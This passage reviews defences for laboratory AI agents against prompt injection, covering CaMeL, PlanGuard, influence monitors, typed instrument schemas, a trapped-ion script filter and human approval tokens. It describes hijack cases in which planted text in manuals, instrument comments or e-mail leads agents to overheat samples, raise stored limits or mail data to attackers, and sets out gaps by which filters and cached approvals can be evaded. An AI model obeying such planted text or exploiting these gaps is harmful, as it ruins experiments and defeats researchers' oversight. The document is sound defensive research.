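Some agents ignore the hidden instructions in fixed attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks per model in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on the older GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, 2.1 per cent, but this may not indicate resistance. It completed only 27.8 per cent of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

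Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because the attacks did not adapt. An adaptive test of an earlier model in the same family supports the warning. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had GPT-5 write and refine attacks on another copy of itself. They report that about 5 per cent of attacks succeeded, rising to about 30 per cent when success in any of four independent attempts counted. The two figures must measure somewhat different things, because four attempts at 5 per cent each can't give more than 20 per cent. Still, an attacker who can keep trying does much better than the single-attempt rate suggests.

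Attack texts that Hofer and colleagues had tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5. This gives some protection against attackers with few resources, but anyone can rent access to a commercial model and test attacks on it.

The good results may also not carry over to agents that operate machines. In the ArmedAgent tests, most injections succeeded even on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.5. One possible explanation is that developers have had time to train models against attacks like those in AgentDojo, which dates from 2024, but few will have trained them against forged driver updates.

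### Writing the program before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two language models with an ordinary program, called an interpreter, between them. This design does not depend on a model's ability to recognize an attack. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete Python program for the task. It never receives what the tools return. A second, quarantined model extracts the data the Python program needs from the untrusted text, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs the Python program and makes the tool calls.

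Suppose the researcher asks the agent to find the right incubation temperature in the manual, incubate the plate for 30 minutes and measure it. The planning model writes a program that does the following:

1. Fetch the manual.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the temperature, as a number.
3. Set the shaker to that number, shake for 30 minutes and stop.
4. Wait until the shaker is still, then have the arm carry the plate to the reader.

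A hidden order in the manual may deceive the quarantined model, but the model can only return a number. It can't change the stored limit (command C), because no line of the program does that. It also can't send the arm early (command D), because the order of the steps was fixed before anyone opened the manual. It can still return 65 instead of 37, and the program will then ruin the samples as in command B. If the researcher had given the temperature in the request, the hidden order could not have changed it.

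CaMeL's interpreter also guards against forged values by tagging each value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A security policy can check these tags before each tool call. For example, a laboratory might accept any permitted temperature from the researcher, but accept one from a manual only if it is between 30 and 40 °C. Somebody has to write that policy, and its quality is limited by how well they know the experiment.

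Information-flow control is the older idea behind these tags. Software labels each piece of information as trusted or untrusted, carries the label over to anything derived from it, and refuses sensitive actions that depend on untrusted information. This is straightforward in ordinary code but harder once information has passed through a language model, because it is hard to tell which sentence in the input produced a given output. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some systems ask another language model to decide. That brings back the unreliable judgement the method was meant to avoid. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, so the problem does not arise in the plan itself.

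### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion on 112 multi-step professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialist agents. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. One of CaMeL's designers is a co-author, so the study is unlikely to exaggerate the drop. *AutoDojo*, from a different group, found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

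One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for results it has not seen, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. For an instrument, the driver's documentation must state which field holds the reading and what unit it is in. Writing this is a modest amount of work that a laboratory would do once per device.

The guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all used CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent to send. The third agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added an e-mail to the attacker. This can be prevented by passing instructions and data between agents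 through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. With that change, the average attack success rate across the five models fell from 0.2 per cent to zero, but performance on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

Some designs reduce task completion less, such as ROPE, which lets a sensitive value into a tool call only if the value can be traced to the user. In *AutoDojo*, ROPE lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded in no more than 11 per cent of any kind of task. Ma and colleagues, who ran this test, helped to design ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. ROPE's rule also fits a bank transfer better than an experiment, where the most important values come from instruments, not from the user.

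### When a reading has to change the next step

Many defences treat any influence from outside data as suspicious. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) explicitly assumes that outside data should not influence the agent's decisions when nobody is attacking. Its isolated planner lists the permitted actions from the user's request alone, and the system blocks any tool that isn't on the list. In the paper's test, this cut attack success from 72.8 per cent to zero. When PlanGuard also required the settings to match exactly, it wrongly blocked between 27 and 38 per cent of harmless actions. Adding a language model to review mismatches reduced this to between 1 and 3 per cent. But the reviewer also reads the agent's reasoning, which the planted text may already have shaped, and the test included no attacks aimed at the reviewer.

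An agent running an experiment has to let outside data influence its decisions. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed, all published by October 2025, can't support them. They built a benchmark of these tasks and tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. Progent stopped almost all attacks that called for a forbidden tool, but the agent then completed fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks. In *AutoDojo*, where fewer decisions depended on the data, Progent had reduced task completion by at most 7 points. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a defence will reduce task completion as little as it did on office tasks.

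The tested defences also did little against false values and false states, such as an invented weather report that sends the agent down the wrong branch. This is because the defences check whether the agent is allowed to use a tool, and these attacks involve tools it is allowed to use.

Monitors that look for outside influence have the opposite weakness of flagging legitimate work. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice and lets it look up her account number. The number has to influence the payment, although only the user chose whom to pay. Useful laboratory measurements similarly have to influence an agent's actions without determining what it is authorized to do. In 24 matched cases, the researchers kept the authorized action identical and moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate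 tool result. The warning signal rose in all 24, and on average it rose more than when the action really was unauthorized. In a separate test, a monitor that examined influential text cut attack success from 16 per cent to zero, but it also cut completed tasks from 60 to 28 per cent.

### A plate reader with a number and a comment

A laboratory can instead decide beforehand which part of a result may influence the experiment, and how. In an invented example, a plate reader returns a number and a free-text comment, and a researcher wants to know which salt concentration gives a reading of 1.0. Before the first measurement, the planning model writes a program that starts at a concentration of 25 millimolar (mM) and takes eight readings. The program raises the concentration by 5 mM after a reading below 1.0 and otherwise lowers it by 5 mM. It keeps the concentration between 5 and 45 mM, and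 it stops if the reading is not a number between 0 and 4. It saves the comment for the researcher without showing it to the planning model.

| What the plate reader returns | What the program does |
|---|---|
| A true reading of 0.8 | Raises the concentration by 5 mM, as the researcher intended |
| A comment ordering the agent to heat the plate to 65 °C | Saves the comment. No line of the program uses the heater |
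| Words in place of the number | Stops and alerts the researcher |
| A forged reading of 0.8 when the true value is 1.2 | Raises the concentration, which is the wrong direction |
| A true comment that there is foam in the well | Saves the comment and acts on a bad reading |

The reading steers the experiment, but only along paths the program already contains. Eight readings allow seven choices between up and down, so there are at most 128 possible sequences, all between 5 and 45 mM. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee.

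Forged readings can still be serious for the researcher. Four forged low readings take the program from 25 to 45 mM, and it may then report 45 as the best concentration when the true answer is 30. The result is wrong even though nothing has broken and every value was in range. This is data poisoning, not hijacking. To detect this, the laboratory could measure a reference sample of known value in every round, or repeat the last reading on another instrument. An attacker who controls the reader's whole output could also forge the reference value, but not the second instrument's reading. Forging numbers usually requires control of the driver or the data file, whereas many more people can write a comment, so the design at least blocks the easier attack.

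Hiding the comment can also deprive the agent of useful information. In Genentech's trial the agent mistook the effects of foam for software bugs, and a comment from the reader might have been the only record of the foam. A compromise is to let a quarantined model read the comment and choose one of three codes: "no problem", "possible foam", or "other". The program repeats the reading if the code is "possible foam" and stops if it is "other". An attacker who writes the comment can still cause a needless repeat or stop, or hide a real problem, but can't add a new action.

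Unexpected results are harder for the program to handle. If all eight readings come back at 0.1, it raises the concentration to 45 mM and keeps it there. A researcher would suspect that the protein had clumped or that somebody had forgotten a reagent, and would test for that next. The program can't do this unless its writer anticipated the problem. It could stop and wait for a person, which is safe but may waste a night and the samples.

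Alternatively, the planning model could read the eight numbers, but not the comment, and write a new program. Eight numbers leave almost no room for a written instruction, but forged numbers could still lead to steps that the first program never contained, such as heating the plate, so CaMeL's original guarantee would no longer hold. The laboratory would have to set limits in advance, outside the model, on the tools and ranges that any new program could use. None of these studies tried such a scheme on an instrument. It would probably suit routine screens and titrations but not troubleshooting, because finding an unknown fault requires reading the comments, logs and manuals that the scheme keeps from the planner.

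## Which commands can be blocked whatever the agent has read?

A program can check a command after the model writes it, regardless of what the model has read. It can block commands with out-of-range values, undefined commands, and any use of a device that the laboratory has put off limits. It can't block a command that is usually fine but wrong for the current experiment, unless someone has recorded what that experiment needs. The check also fails if the agent can edit it or reach the device by another route.

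### Checks between the agent and the device

The mildest restriction gives the agent commands that read and withholds those that write. An agent that can read the shaker's temperature but not set it can't overheat a plate. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a finer version, a framework called InstrMCP that sorts tools into safe, unsafe and dangerous classes and gives the agent only selected classes. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, points out that some measurements use up material or expose a specimen. A laboratory therefore has to sort commands by their physical effect.

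Where the agent does need to write, a program can fix the form of each command. In *PUDA* (2026), a control system for self-driving laboratories, the agent picks a named command and supplies its values, but can't rewrite the low-level device code during an experiment. Each value can also have a type and a unit. If the shaker's command takes degrees Celsius and the agent mistakenly sends a Fahrenheit value of 98.6, the program can't detect the wrong unit, but it blocks the command because 98.6 is outside the allowed range of 4 to 80.

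That range is the declared limit. PhysKit, the toolkit in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), sets its limits at values the hardware can sustain, which are lower than the hardware's absolute maximum. It also rejects any proposal that omits a required setting rather than filling in a default, because a default that suits one experiment may ruin another.

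An interlock works below all this software. According to Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a manual page for a robot that handles sample plates, pressing the red button interrupts the interlock circuit and disables the motors. No command from an agent can keep them running. But someone has to press the button, so equipment that runs overnight also needs interlocks that trip automatically, such as a thermal cut-out on a heater.

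The strictest option is to leave a dangerous device unconnected.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), a paper about large shared instruments, recommends putting travel ranges, speed limits and forbidden combinations of device states in firmware (the software built into a device) or in the control software wherever possible, and otherwise in ordinary tool code. This is because a model may misapply a limit that it only reads. A check at a lower level leaves fewer ways around it. For example, a firmware limit also applies to commands sent from the manufacturer's control window, which bypass any limit in the agent's tool code.

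| Check | Where it has to sit | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate read and write commands | The program that offers tools to the agent | Another route to the device, such as a command line |
| Typed values with units | That program or the driver | A general tool that passes raw commands to the device |
| Declared limit | Firmware or control software, with stored values that only a person can change | Permission for the agent's account to edit the stored values |
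| Interlock | The device's wiring or lowest-level control | Someone who disables it by hand |
| Withheld device | No connection, or a refusal in the control software | Someone who connects it later for convenience |

### A microscope that refuses 95 degrees

dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, developed typed commands for electron microscopes. Each of their 30 tools has a schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the arguments it accepts, with their types, units and ranges. The stage may tilt between −80 and +80 degrees, for example, and an exposure may last between a thousandth of a second and 60 seconds. The server that holds the schemas also rejects any argument it does not recognize.

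In one test, a user told the agent to tilt the stage to 95 degrees. The agent sent that value, and the server rejected it before any microscope code ran. The rejection did not depend on how the user phrased the request or how the agent justified it, so the server would also have rejected the command if a sentence planted in something the agent read had prompted it.

The server's error message included the limit, and the agent then proposed a value within range. This feedback helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it could also lead a hijacked agent to replace one harmful command with another. If a shaker rejects 95 °C and reports that the maximum is 80 °C, the agent may next request 80 °C, which passes the check and still ruins the protein. A laboratory could reduce this risk by pausing the run after an out-of-range request, though harmless errors would then cause some interruptions.

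dos Reis and Dravid call their method "bounded execution" and expressly avoid calling it safety. They place it at the bottom of four layers, with interlocks, operator approval and facility policy above it. All 120 of their deterministic tests passed, but only 22 of these tested the schemas, and everything ran on a simulator. They have left the results on real microscopes to a separate disclosure connected with a patent application. The program that would pass commands to the manufacturer's software also trusts whatever calls it from the same computer. The schemas therefore protect the microscope only as long as the agent can't run code of its own there.

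### A filter for a trapped-ion experiment

Many agents write code, and a schema for single commands can't cover a program that contains hundreds of them. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), physicists at Duke University and the University of Maryland, describe a filter they built for such programs. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes control programs for an experiment that holds charged atoms in an electric trap and manipulates them with lasers. They assume that the agent has no malicious aims but may send unsafe commands after faulty reasoning or after reading adversarial text, for instance in an experiment log or an error message. The filter therefore doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

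The agent connects only to the filter, which runs under its own account with few privileges. A script passes through it as follows:

1. The agent submits the script as a tool call.
2. A code checker searches the script for forbidden operations, mainly ones that would let it act on the host computer instead of the instruments.
3. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the devices. It records every frequency, voltage and pulse that the script would have produced.
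4. The filter compares each recorded operation with the limits that the operator has set for that device. One value out of range blocks the whole call.
5. If everything is within limits, the filter issues an authorization token, a record of approval that a call must carry to get any further.
6. The control software runs the script and returns the data and logs to the agent. The filter adds the call and its decision to a log that nobody can overwrite.

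Each automatic token works once, for a call with exactly the contents the filter examined. If a token approved the shaker in general, an agent could obtain it for a call setting 37 °C and use it for one setting 65 °C. Tokens are single-use because repeating even an approved call can do harm, as when a pipetting robot adds the same reagent twice.

The filter blocks by default and sends a call to a person if the simulator is unavailable, can't reach a definite result, or doesn't model the instrument. In one experiment, the agent had to adjust a separate waveform generator that drove a magnetic coil, and an operator issued the tokens for it by hand. A token issued by a person can allow repeated use and stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it, so it gives the agent more freedom than an automatically issued one.

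The team kept two especially hazardous devices from the agent. One is a doser that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The simulator's record includes it, but the operator's settings mark it as denied, so the filter rejects any script that uses it. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a bench power supply on its own cable, and the agent has no interface to it. The doser's protection depends on the filter, but the oven would stay out of reach even if the filter failed, provided that nobody gives the agent a path to that power supply.

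### What happened to 1,932 scripts

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own filter at the Maryland site, on live control hardware but without trapped ions. A language model or a person wrote 1,932 scripts, each with a predicted outcome. Of these, 631 were realistic calibration scripts and 1,301 probed the filter. About 250 further tests directly targeted the filter's internal parts, such as its handling of tokens.

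| Scripts | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 631 legitimate calibrations | All approved |
| Requests that exceeded a configured limit or that the filter recognized as forbidden | Blocked |
| Actions whose safety the design leaves to the operator | Approved |
| Scripts that reached one of the remaining gaps | Approved |
| Code that the simulator could not evaluate | No verdict, recorded separately |

The filter's main job was to block values beyond a configured limit, and it rejected every deliberate attempt to command one, including attempts that built the value up gradually over a loop. Nobody managed to reuse a token, even with simultaneous requests, or transfer it to another tool, and nobody could forge or erase the log.

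QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland laboratory, reports that the filter correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. That holds only if "unsafe" leaves out the scripts that passed through the gaps. Three gaps remain:

- The code checker can't recognize every way of writing a forbidden operation.
- The simulator lacks some features of the real drivers, so its record may differ from what the hardware would do.
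- A separate software route can run a file before the filter has reviewed it. The team left it open for convenience and plans to close it.

Wang and colleagues propose that the code checker use a list of permitted constructs instead of a list of forbidden ones. In their data, the code that evaded the checker looked structurally different from ordinary calibration code, so such a list would have separated the two. It would also reject legitimate scripts that use a construct missing from the list. They have not yet tested the proposal.

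Other approvals depend on what the operator has configured. If several lasers drive the same beam, each can be within its own limit while their combined power is too high, and the filter detects this only if someone has set a limit for the total. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about unlisted devices. Their description of the design says that the filter blocks a script that uses a device without configured limits, but their table of the filter's boundaries lists undeclared channels as passing. Anyone adopting the system should test how it handles unlisted devices before connecting something dangerous.

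The absence of false rejections is useful because laboratories tend to switch off a safeguard that keeps refusing good work. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to the filter's fixed rules, which don't involve a language model. But fixed rules guarantee only that the same script gets the same verdict, and a badly chosen limit would reject good scripts every time. The 631 scripts were also of the kinds that the team already ran, and included no legitimate experiments whose code reacts to a measurement. The filter rejects such code on purpose when it recognizes it.

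In all of these tests, the attackers submitted the harmful scripts themselves instead of planting text in a log to see what the agent would write. This directly tests what the filter does once an agent has been hijacked, but not how often hijacking would happen.

### Code that waits for a measurement

The simulator must return a value whenever a script takes a measurement. In this system, the simulated light detector always counts zero photons, so the script always follows the branch for a zero count.

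Suppose a script for the shaker takes a reading, keeps the plate at 37 °C if the reading is below 1.0, and otherwise heats it to 95 °C. With a simulated reading of zero, the record shows the plate only at 37 °C, and every operation in it is within limits. On the real instrument, a reading of 1.2 makes the script heat the plate to 95 °C, a step the filter never checked.

Simulating every possible path soon becomes impractical because each two-way decision can double the number of paths, so 20 decisions can produce more than a million. If a loop repeats until a reading reaches some target, the number of paths isn't fixed in advance, and no general method can prove that such a loop will end. The filter therefore rejects scripts in which it recognizes this kind of branching. Wang and colleagues make no guarantee about scripts in which the filter misses it.

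The restriction hardly limited them because their calibrations fix every operation before the first reading. The agent looks at the results afterwards and submits a new script. A laboratory could run the salt-concentration screen from the previous section in the same way, with a separate script for each of the eight readings.

For slow instruments, a simpler solution is to check each command when it reaches the driver. This covers every branch, because the driver receives the actual 95 °C, so the check doesn't have to rely on a prediction. A heated shaker takes minutes to change temperature, so a check lasting a few milliseconds makes no difference. Such a check is harder to fit into a trapped-ion sequence, where operations can follow each other within nanoseconds.

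### Approvals that outlast the limits

Simulating a script takes time, so the filter stores a hash of each script it approves, which is a short code computed from the script's exact contents. If the agent later submits an identical script, the hash matches and the filter issues a new token without another simulation. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the filter reviews the script again.

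The stored approval has no expiry date and doesn't record which limits applied when it was granted. Suppose the shaker's limit is 80 °C on Monday, when the filter approves a script that heats to 75 °C. On Tuesday the laboratory finds that its new plates warp at 70 °C and lowers the limit to 65 °C. On Wednesday the agent submits Monday's script again, and it runs at 75 °C. The operator has to cancel the old approval by hand, because the filter doesn't detect changes to the limits or identify the approvals they affect.

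Wang and colleagues made this choice because re-simulating every stored script after each adjustment would be too slow during routine tuning. The filter might avoid this delay by storing a hash of the relevant limits beside the hash of the script, and accepting an old approval only if both still match. It would then re-simulate a script only when someone resubmitted it after a change, and the operator would have one less thing to remember.

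### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

The trapped-ion filter works with one family of control systems, and other laboratories would need to build simulators of similar quality. The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is meant to work more widely. *LAP* (2026) observes that earlier laboratory standards assume client software programmed in advance with the exact command to issue. An MHS driver also includes a description of the device for a model to read.

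Anthropic explains that the owner of a device writes this description in ordinary language, as a set of tags, or has an agent interview them and write it. The tags cover facts that may not be in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses them to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

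QuEra, a quantum-computing company and one of the first users of MHS, states in *Holding the Light* (2026) that MHS enforces the declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. QuEra gave Claude control of about $0.7 million worth of laser equipment within limits set by people. Claude tried roughly 12,500 settings while tuning the laser, and none made it jump to the wrong mode of operation. This is encouraging, but nobody was attacking the system. QuEra's setup also reversed any setting that made the laser lose its lock, so the result can't be attributed to the declared limits alone.

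The driver is the right place to enforce limits, but the protection depends on the tags, and Zhu and Cai note that a driver can't infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. If the agent that conducts the interview has read a forged manual, it may also suggest a wrong limit, such as a maximum of 110 °C for a shaker that should stop at 80 °C. If the owner accepts that limit without checking, the driver will enforce it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify who may edit the tags or the reference file later.

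Outsiders can't settle such questions yet. At the end of August 2026, noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis by a technology consultancy, found no public specification, conformance tests or written security model for the standard. In November, Anthropic's announcement still described the standard as a research preview that would become open source later.

In the preview's one small safety test, a team at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, then deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. noze reports that the system blocked all six before any device moved.

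This shows that checks before a run can cover more than numbers, since no temperature range would reveal a missing plate. It is little evidence about hijacking, because all six were ordinary faults and none involved an out-of-range setting, an altered limit or a planted instruction. Six is also a small number, so even if these were a random sample of possible faults, a perfect result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 54 per cent.

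Carnegie Mellon's plate reader has no programming interface, only a control window on a computer screen, so any limit on commands has to be built into the program that operates the window. The limit holds only if the agent has no other access to that computer.

### Permission for a particular call

The limits described so far apply to a device, but a system can also tie permission to a task, so that an agent may use the shaker for one particular incubation and nothing else. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) examines what MCP-style software that connects agents to tools must check for this to work.

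Liu set out eight rules. Under one, a tool description can't grant permission, however it is worded. Under another, a person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. A third requires the system to check the resource a call will really affect, which may differ from the one the caller names. In a laboratory, that check would stop an agent from moving one shaker with a call that names another.

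Liu then scripted 18 violations of the rules and 25 legitimate jobs, using simulated notes, files and deliveries. Without any checks on execution, all 18 violations succeeded. With a set of common precautions, including a scan of tool descriptions and an operator who accepted every approval request, 11 still succeeded. When the operator declined every request instead, 3 succeeded, but the agent finished only 14 of the 25 jobs. Two separately built systems that enforced all eight rules stopped all 18 violations and completed all 25 jobs. Since Liu wrote both the rules and the violations, this result mainly confirms that the systems work as he designed them to.

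A harder test used live models on AgentDojo tasks, with instructions planted in the material the models read. Without the controllers, DeepSeek's model carried out the attacker's goal in 4 sessions. With the controllers, it made 10 calls toward such goals, and all 10 were blocked. The planted text reached OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 sessions, but the model never tried to follow it, so its runs show only the controllers' drawbacks.

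The controllers also refused 40 calls that had nothing to do with an attack. The permissions came from a reference solution to each task, and a call had to match its important details. Most of these refusals happened because a date, a title or the name of a message channel differed. In 13 sessions, the agent failed a task that it had completed in the matching session without a controller. The delay was negligible, since a whole tool call took less than a thousandth of a second at the median, compared with 4.6 seconds for each request to the GPT model.

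Permissions this narrow could block some commands that are within a device's range, though Liu did not test laboratory instruments. A permission for "shaker, 37 °C, 30 minutes" would block a change to 65 °C, but also a harmless correction to 36.5 °C after a calibration, so a researcher would probably want to permit a narrow range instead of a single value.

### Commands A, B and C

In the invented shaker case, three of the hijacked agent's commands concern the temperature or its limit. The table assumes that the agent has no other way to control the heater.

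| Check | A. Set 95 °C | B. Set 65 °C | C. Raise the stored limit to 110 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range stated only in the tool description | Depends on the model | Passes | Depends on the model and on the agent's permissions |
| Driver enforces 4 to 80 °C | Stopped | Passes | Stopped only if the agent can't write the limit |
| Driver enforces 36 to 38 °C for this run | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped only if the agent can't write the limit |
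| Thermal cut-out at 85 °C | Heating ends at 85 °C, too late for the protein | Passes | The new limit is saved, but the heater can't go above 85 °C |
| Heater not connected to the agent | Stopped | Stopped | No effect through this agent, but other users may rely on the limit |

Any program that enforces the range will block **Command A**. The cut-out does little to protect protein samples, which are ruined well below 85 °C, but it can prevent a fire or a melted plate when the software has failed.

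Command B passes every check that concerns only the shaker. Wang and colleagues designed their filter to guarantee that a script stays within hardware limits, and deliberately did not have it check whether the experiment is sensible. To stop B, the laboratory needs a second, narrower range for the run.

Two systems come close to this. PhysKit has ranges for each campaign, or connected series of experiments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that worked with a real liquid chromatograph and mass spectrometer, instruments that separate and identify the substances in a sample. A researcher approved the campaign's limits. The agent could choose measurements within them but could not change them or access the instruments directly. Even with these restrictions, it noticed failed sample transfers and found the best of the oxidants it was comparing, and a separate analysis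 of the data gave the same ranking.

In PhysKit the user and the agent set the ranges together, so it matters when they do it. If the agent has already read the hostile manual, it may propose a range of 30 to 70 °C, and a setting of 65 °C will pass. A researcher can avoid this by taking the range from the original protocol before the agent starts reading.

A temperature range also doesn't restrict the agent's other decisions. In the Carnegie Mellon trial, the agent judged a result too poor, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment at half the top concentration, without asking anyone. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* says the team had deliberately delegated this authority, and separates the right to judge a result from the right to use another plate or change the experiment. A laboratory that wants to withhold any of these rights needs a separate limit for each. Some experiments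 can't have a narrow temperature range. To find the temperature at which a protein unfolds, for example, a researcher has to let the agent set temperatures of 65 °C and above.

Whether **Command C** can be blocked depends on who may write the limits. In the ArmedAgent tests, the agent could write them. In the trapped-ion system, the operator writes the limits and the agent's only connection is to the filter. A laboratory with simpler equipment can do something similar by keeping the limits on another computer, or in a file that the agent's account can read but not change, and by requiring a person to log in separately to raise them. Letting the agent lower limits without asking is also risky, even though it looks safe, because the attacker in ArmedAgent asked for exactly that by e-mail.

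If command C has already succeeded, restoring the old limit may not be enough. In a system that stores approvals the way the trapped-ion filter does, every script approved while the limit was 110 °C would stay approved after someone reset it to 80 °C. The laboratory would also have to cancel those approvals and check the log for scripts that ran while the limit was raised.

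## When must a person approve a command, and what does approval prevent?

Command B, which sets the shaker to 65 °C, passes any check that covers only what the shaker can do. A researcher who knows that the protocol specifies 37 °C can still reject it, so several systems make the agent ask a person before it acts. This works if the person reads the actual command, knows what the experiment requires and is there to answer. Software can ensure that the command that runs is the one the person approved, but not that the person read it before approving it.

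### Approval for every change

The simplest rule lets the agent read freely but makes it ask for approval before every command that changes something. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent built with this rule for the Experiment Orchestration System (EOS), which schedules experiments across laboratory devices. The agent, which has more than 40 tools, can inspect a device or query the results database without asking, but it needs the user's explicit approval to submit an experiment or operate a device.

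Planted text can still reach the agent because reading needs no approval. The person's first chance to stop an attack is when the agent tries to act on that text.

A single approval can also cover many tasks. In one demonstration, the EOS agent submitted a campaign of 30 colour-mixing experiments in a simulated laboratory. Each experiment had seven tasks, for a total of 210. A separate optimizer chose new settings based on earlier results, so the user could not have known most of the settings in advance. In practice, the user approves a procedure and the ranges within which it may vary.

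EOS shows the plan as a diagram drawn from the same data that the software will run, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. The user still has to understand the experiment to find a mistake in the plan. When Angelopoulos and colleagues asked for a 15-task crystallization campaign based on an existing robotic platform, the agent's first version optimized only the yield, while the original also optimized purity and the removal of impurities. The agent also planned to vary a shaking speed that the original kept constant. The team could compare the plan with the original, but a user approving a new experiment has nothing to compare it with. The team measured how often the agent wrote a correct protocol and how many clicks it saved, but not how often users noticed a wrong one.

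InstrMCP, the framework in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, requires approval more often. In its "unsafe" mode, the agent changes instrument settings by writing code in a notebook that it shares with the researcher. Before the agent can add, edit, delete or run a cell (a block of code), the researcher must approve the action in a dialog. Some of these actions, such as deleting a cell, affect no instrument, but others start a long series of changes. One example in the paper steps a magnet through 200 field values between −9 and 9 tesla.

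The researcher has to work out from the code what the instrument will do. If a line heats the shaker to a stored value, that value may be set in a cell they approved an hour earlier. The agent can also define new tools during an experiment, and InstrMCP keeps them after a restart. These tools require the same approvals, but someone who approves a call to one next month may know only its name and description.

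InstrMCP's "dangerous" mode grants every request automatically. The developers intend it for simulations and for experiments whose safe settings are well understood. They used it in all 1,850 benchmark runs, so those runs did not test the approval dialog. They also excluded high-risk operations, such as changing the temperature of a cryostat (a very cold refrigerator), because these would need interlocks in addition to consent.

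### Four classes of command

*LAP*, the design for a Lab Agent Protocol, requires a person's approval only for actions that are hazardous, costly or hard to reverse. Its designers at Shiyanjia Lab published it in June 2026 without an implementation or trials. Under LAP, each function of an instrument belongs to one of four safety classes. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Class | What it covers | Who has to approve | Example |
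|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stops | Nobody | Stop the robot arm |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and harmless operations | Nobody | Shake a plate of water |
| S2 | Operations that use up an irreplaceable sample, cost a lot or are hard to reverse | A person, for that one task or through a standing permission | Heat the only plate of a rare protein |
| S3 | Hazards such as lasers, high voltage, or robots moving near people | A human safety authority. The instrument must also report that its interlocks are in order | Move the arm while someone works beside it |

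LAP lets an agent trigger an emergency stop even if its other permissions are narrow. A hijacked agent could use this to spoil a run, but the designers consider it worse if someone can't stop a runaway instrument because they lack permission.

An instrument function has the same class whatever sample is on the instrument. A laboratory would probably put the shaker's heating function in S1, because heating water to 65 °C is routine and reversible. Command B would then run without anyone's approval. If the laboratory put heating in S2, someone would have to approve every harmless incubation as well, or give a standing permission that covers such incubations.

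Suppose it chooses S2 and requires a fresh approval each time. An incubation then goes as follows:

1. The agent asks the shaker's software to heat the plate to 37 °C for 30 minutes.
2. The software checks the settings against the shaker's limits. It would reject command A (95 °C) at this point, without involving a person.
3. It holds the task and requests approval.
4. A person reads the request and signs an authorization token. The token contains a hash of the instrument, the function and the exact settings.
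5. The shaker's software checks the signature, the expiry time and the hash. If they are all valid, it records the token as used and starts heating.

Before computing the hash, the software converts the settings to standard units and puts them in a fixed order, so the same settings always give the same hash. A hijacked agent can't use a token for 37 °C on a request for 65 °C or use the same token twice, as with the automatic tokens in Wang and colleagues' trapped-ion filter. The shaker also rejects a token issued for another shaker.

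However, the hijacked agent can request 65 °C in the first place. If the person signs the request without reading it, the hash will match and the signature will be genuine, but the shaker will still ruin the samples. The log will also show that a person approved the command, which may lead an investigator to blame that person and miss the planted text.

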